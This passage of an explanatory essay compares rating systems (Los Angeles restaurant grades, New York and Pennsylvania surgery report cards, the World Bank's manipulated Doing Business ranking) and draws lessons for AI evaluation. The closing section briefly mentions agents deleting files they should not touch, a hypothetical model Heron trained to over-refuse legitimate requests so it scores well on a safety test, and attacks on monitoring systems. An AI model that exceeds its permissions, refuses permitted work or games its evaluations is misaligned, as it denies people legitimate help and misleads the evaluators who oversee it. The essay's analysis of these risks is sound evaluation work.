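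Ho and colleagues reproduced the result but found that this assumption was wrong. A salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when the grades were introduced. Northern California had no such outbreak, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen faster than in the state as a whole even without grades.

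| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1999 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (introduced grades in 1998) | 20.0 | 11.8 | 41% |
| Orange County (no grades) | 20.3 | 11.0 | 46% |

The researchers also ran the original analysis on the other Southern Californian counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy at the time, yet the estimated effect was about as large as in Los Angeles.

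In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the decline was statistically insignificant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. That comparison is better because the outbreak also affected those counties, so the 20% figure is no longer good evidence for grading.

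The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues had planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, and found that hospital admissions fluctuate so much that even a true 20% effect would be hard to detect. They didn't dispute the rise in inspection scores or the response from diners.

Other evidence suggests that diners do respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that posted San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp, a review site. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

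Inspections are a weakness of restaurant grading. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. If inspectors become more lenient, grades can rise without kitchens getting any cleaner.

### Death rates for heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Patients could use these "report cards" to choose a surgeon, and insurers and large employers could use them to choose hospitals.

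A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them, so both states adjusted for patients' condition. A common way to do this is

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

where a statistical model estimates the expected deaths from facts such as the patients' ages and other illnesses. But surgeons know more about their patients than the model does. Suppose the model gives every patient with diabetes a 4% risk of death, while a surgeon can see that half of them face a 2% risk and the other half 6%. If the surgeon turns away the sicker half, the adjusted death rate among these patients halves with no improvement in skill.

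*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found evidence of this behaviour. The study compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than before, relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly turn away, showed no such shift.

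Among heart-attack patients who had been hospitalized in the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending rose too. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

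Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) reached the opposite conclusion, finding large improvements in the quality of care in New York. There is also evidence that some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and that highly rated hospitals and doctors gained business.

Dranove and colleagues object that the favourable studies looked only at patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the people who would benefit most, deaths among surgical patients can fall while deaths among everyone who needed surgery rise. This objection is serious, but their own evidence on deaths is weak. Mortality among heart-attack patients rose by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, and the increase was only marginally significant. They also found that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which was a clear benefit. Their evidence that surgeons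 avoided sick patients is therefore more convincing than their overall verdict on the report cards.

### A ranking that governments learned to climb

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. Local experts, such as lawyers and accountants, estimated what a hypothetical company would face if it obeyed every regulation, including how many days registration would take. The Bank combined the resulting scores into a single ranking for investors, politicians and the press. A 2005 Bank staff paper compared the effect to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

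Many governments wanted to rise in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, counted more than 50 countries with committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Indonesia's president announced a plan to rise from 109th place to 40th, and Russia's aimed for 20th by 2018. Countries with committees gained about one place per reform, against about half a place for the others. This suggests the committees chose reforms for their effect on the ranking, although better-organised governments may also have carried out better reforms.

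The benefit to businesses is much less clear. *Doing Business* (2021), a review for the Bank by the outside economists Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, points out that most of the supporting research compared countries at a single point in time. Only one of the studies the Bank cited examined whether a country that improved its score then got better results. The indicators also described the law as written. Doshi and colleagues cite research in which companies in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranked countries.

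A government could therefore raise its rank with small, inexpensive technical changes. Changes to the scoring method could also shift the rankings. India rose from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition, and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued that the rise was due more to new methods than to reforms.

That edition also led to the report's end. In the draft, China had fallen from 78th to 85th. The Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how managers and staff looked for a way to raise it. Adding Hong Kong's data would have put China 70th, but that was politically awkward. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have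 helped other countries as well. Staff then altered three of China's data points, which raised its score by less than one point and put it back in 78th place.

The investigators, lawyers hired by the Bank, attributed the pressure to aides of the Bank's president and to Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. Georgieva disagreed with the findings, according to the Associated Press's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). The investigators didn't accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

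World Bank staff altered Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition of the Doing Business report so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time, including on subjects the report scored. Nine of the 15 staff told the Bank's internal auditors that managers had pressured them to manipulate data, and eight of those nine had complied.

In August 2020, the World Bank disclosed irregularities in the data for its *Doing Business* report (*Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). In September 2021, it announced that it was discontinuing the report, noting that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

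### When ratings work, and how AI compares

Four cases are too few to prove which differences between them mattered, but they suggest five conditions that help a rating reduce harm. AI models meet some of these conditions better than cars or restaurants do.

Researchers can test whether a safety rating reduces harm only if they can measure the harm. Car crashes are common enough for them to compare ratings with real injuries. AI evaluators could do something similar for frequent problems, such as agents deleting files they shouldn't touch, if companies recorded these incidents consistently. They can't use incident data to test whether a better weapons score prevents biological attacks, because such attacks are too rare. Even with an average of 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in Los Angeles in the late 1990s, researchers couldn't establish whether restaurant grades reduced food-borne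 illness.

A rating also stays accurate only if the product changes little after the test. A carmaker usually sells a similar car for several years, but a restaurant kitchen can become dirty within days of an inspection. Larkfield can change Heron overnight, so last month's score may not apply to the current version.

AI systems are much cheaper to retest than cars when the test is automated. Euro NCAP crashed more than 1,800 cars to publish more than 600 ratings in its first 20 years, roughly three cars per rating. If each of the university's 1,000 requests costs 10p to send and score, it could retest Heron every week for about £5,200 a year. A fall in the refusal rate from 87% to 80% would be obvious at the next test. Weekly retesting wouldn't work for slower evaluations, such as METR's three-week attacks on companies' monitoring systems.

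The company or person being rated shouldn't choose the sample. Surgeons could choose their patients, and governments helped to nominate the experts who scored their countries. Surgeons' ratings also need to be adjusted for risk because surgeons operate on different patients. An AI evaluator can avoid this adjustment by sending identical requests to every model.

Larkfield can't turn away the university's hardest requests, but it can train Heron to refuse anything that resembles them. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal might then get no answer, much like a very sick patient whom no surgeon will accept. This is another reason to include legitimate requests in safety tests.

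Ratings have more influence when the people using them can easily switch providers. Diners can choose another restaurant, but heart-attack patients usually stay at the first hospital they reach. Some AI customers can change models in an afternoon, while a hospital that has built its software around a model such as Heron might need a year.

Switching does little about weapons misuse, though, because the people at risk are in the position of pedestrians rather than drivers.

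Finally, the people who produce the rating need protection from pressure. The World Bank wanted capital from countries it ranked and also sold them advice, and its staff feared retaliation if they objected. AI evaluators have similar weaknesses when they depend on developers for access or, like Gray Swan, sell protection for the models they grade.

Anyone can rerun a public AI benchmark on a public model, so a falsified result would probably be discovered before long. Outsiders couldn't recalculate the Doing Business scores because the Bank never released the experts' individual answers. They also can't rerun AI tests that use private questions or unreleased models. For those tests, an evaluator could publish a list of every score that changed after the developer saw a draft, with the reason for each change. A similar list would have made China's three altered data points much harder to hide.

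Alfaro and colleagues wanted the Bank to publish the experts' anonymised answers, stop selling advice on how to improve scores and appoint an outside review board. They also wanted it to abolish the overall ranking, partly because a single rank invites interference. Steve Hanke of the Cato Institute, who defended the report, had argued that removing the rankings would destroy the report's usefulness as a policy tool.

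Both arguments have merit, because the publicity that made governments care about their rank also gave them a reason to manipulate it. An AI evaluator that keeps a simple ranking should therefore strengthen its safeguards as its audience grows. The World Bank did not write down many of its controls on data changes until April 2021, 17 years after the first Doing Business report, and it published no more editions of the report after that.
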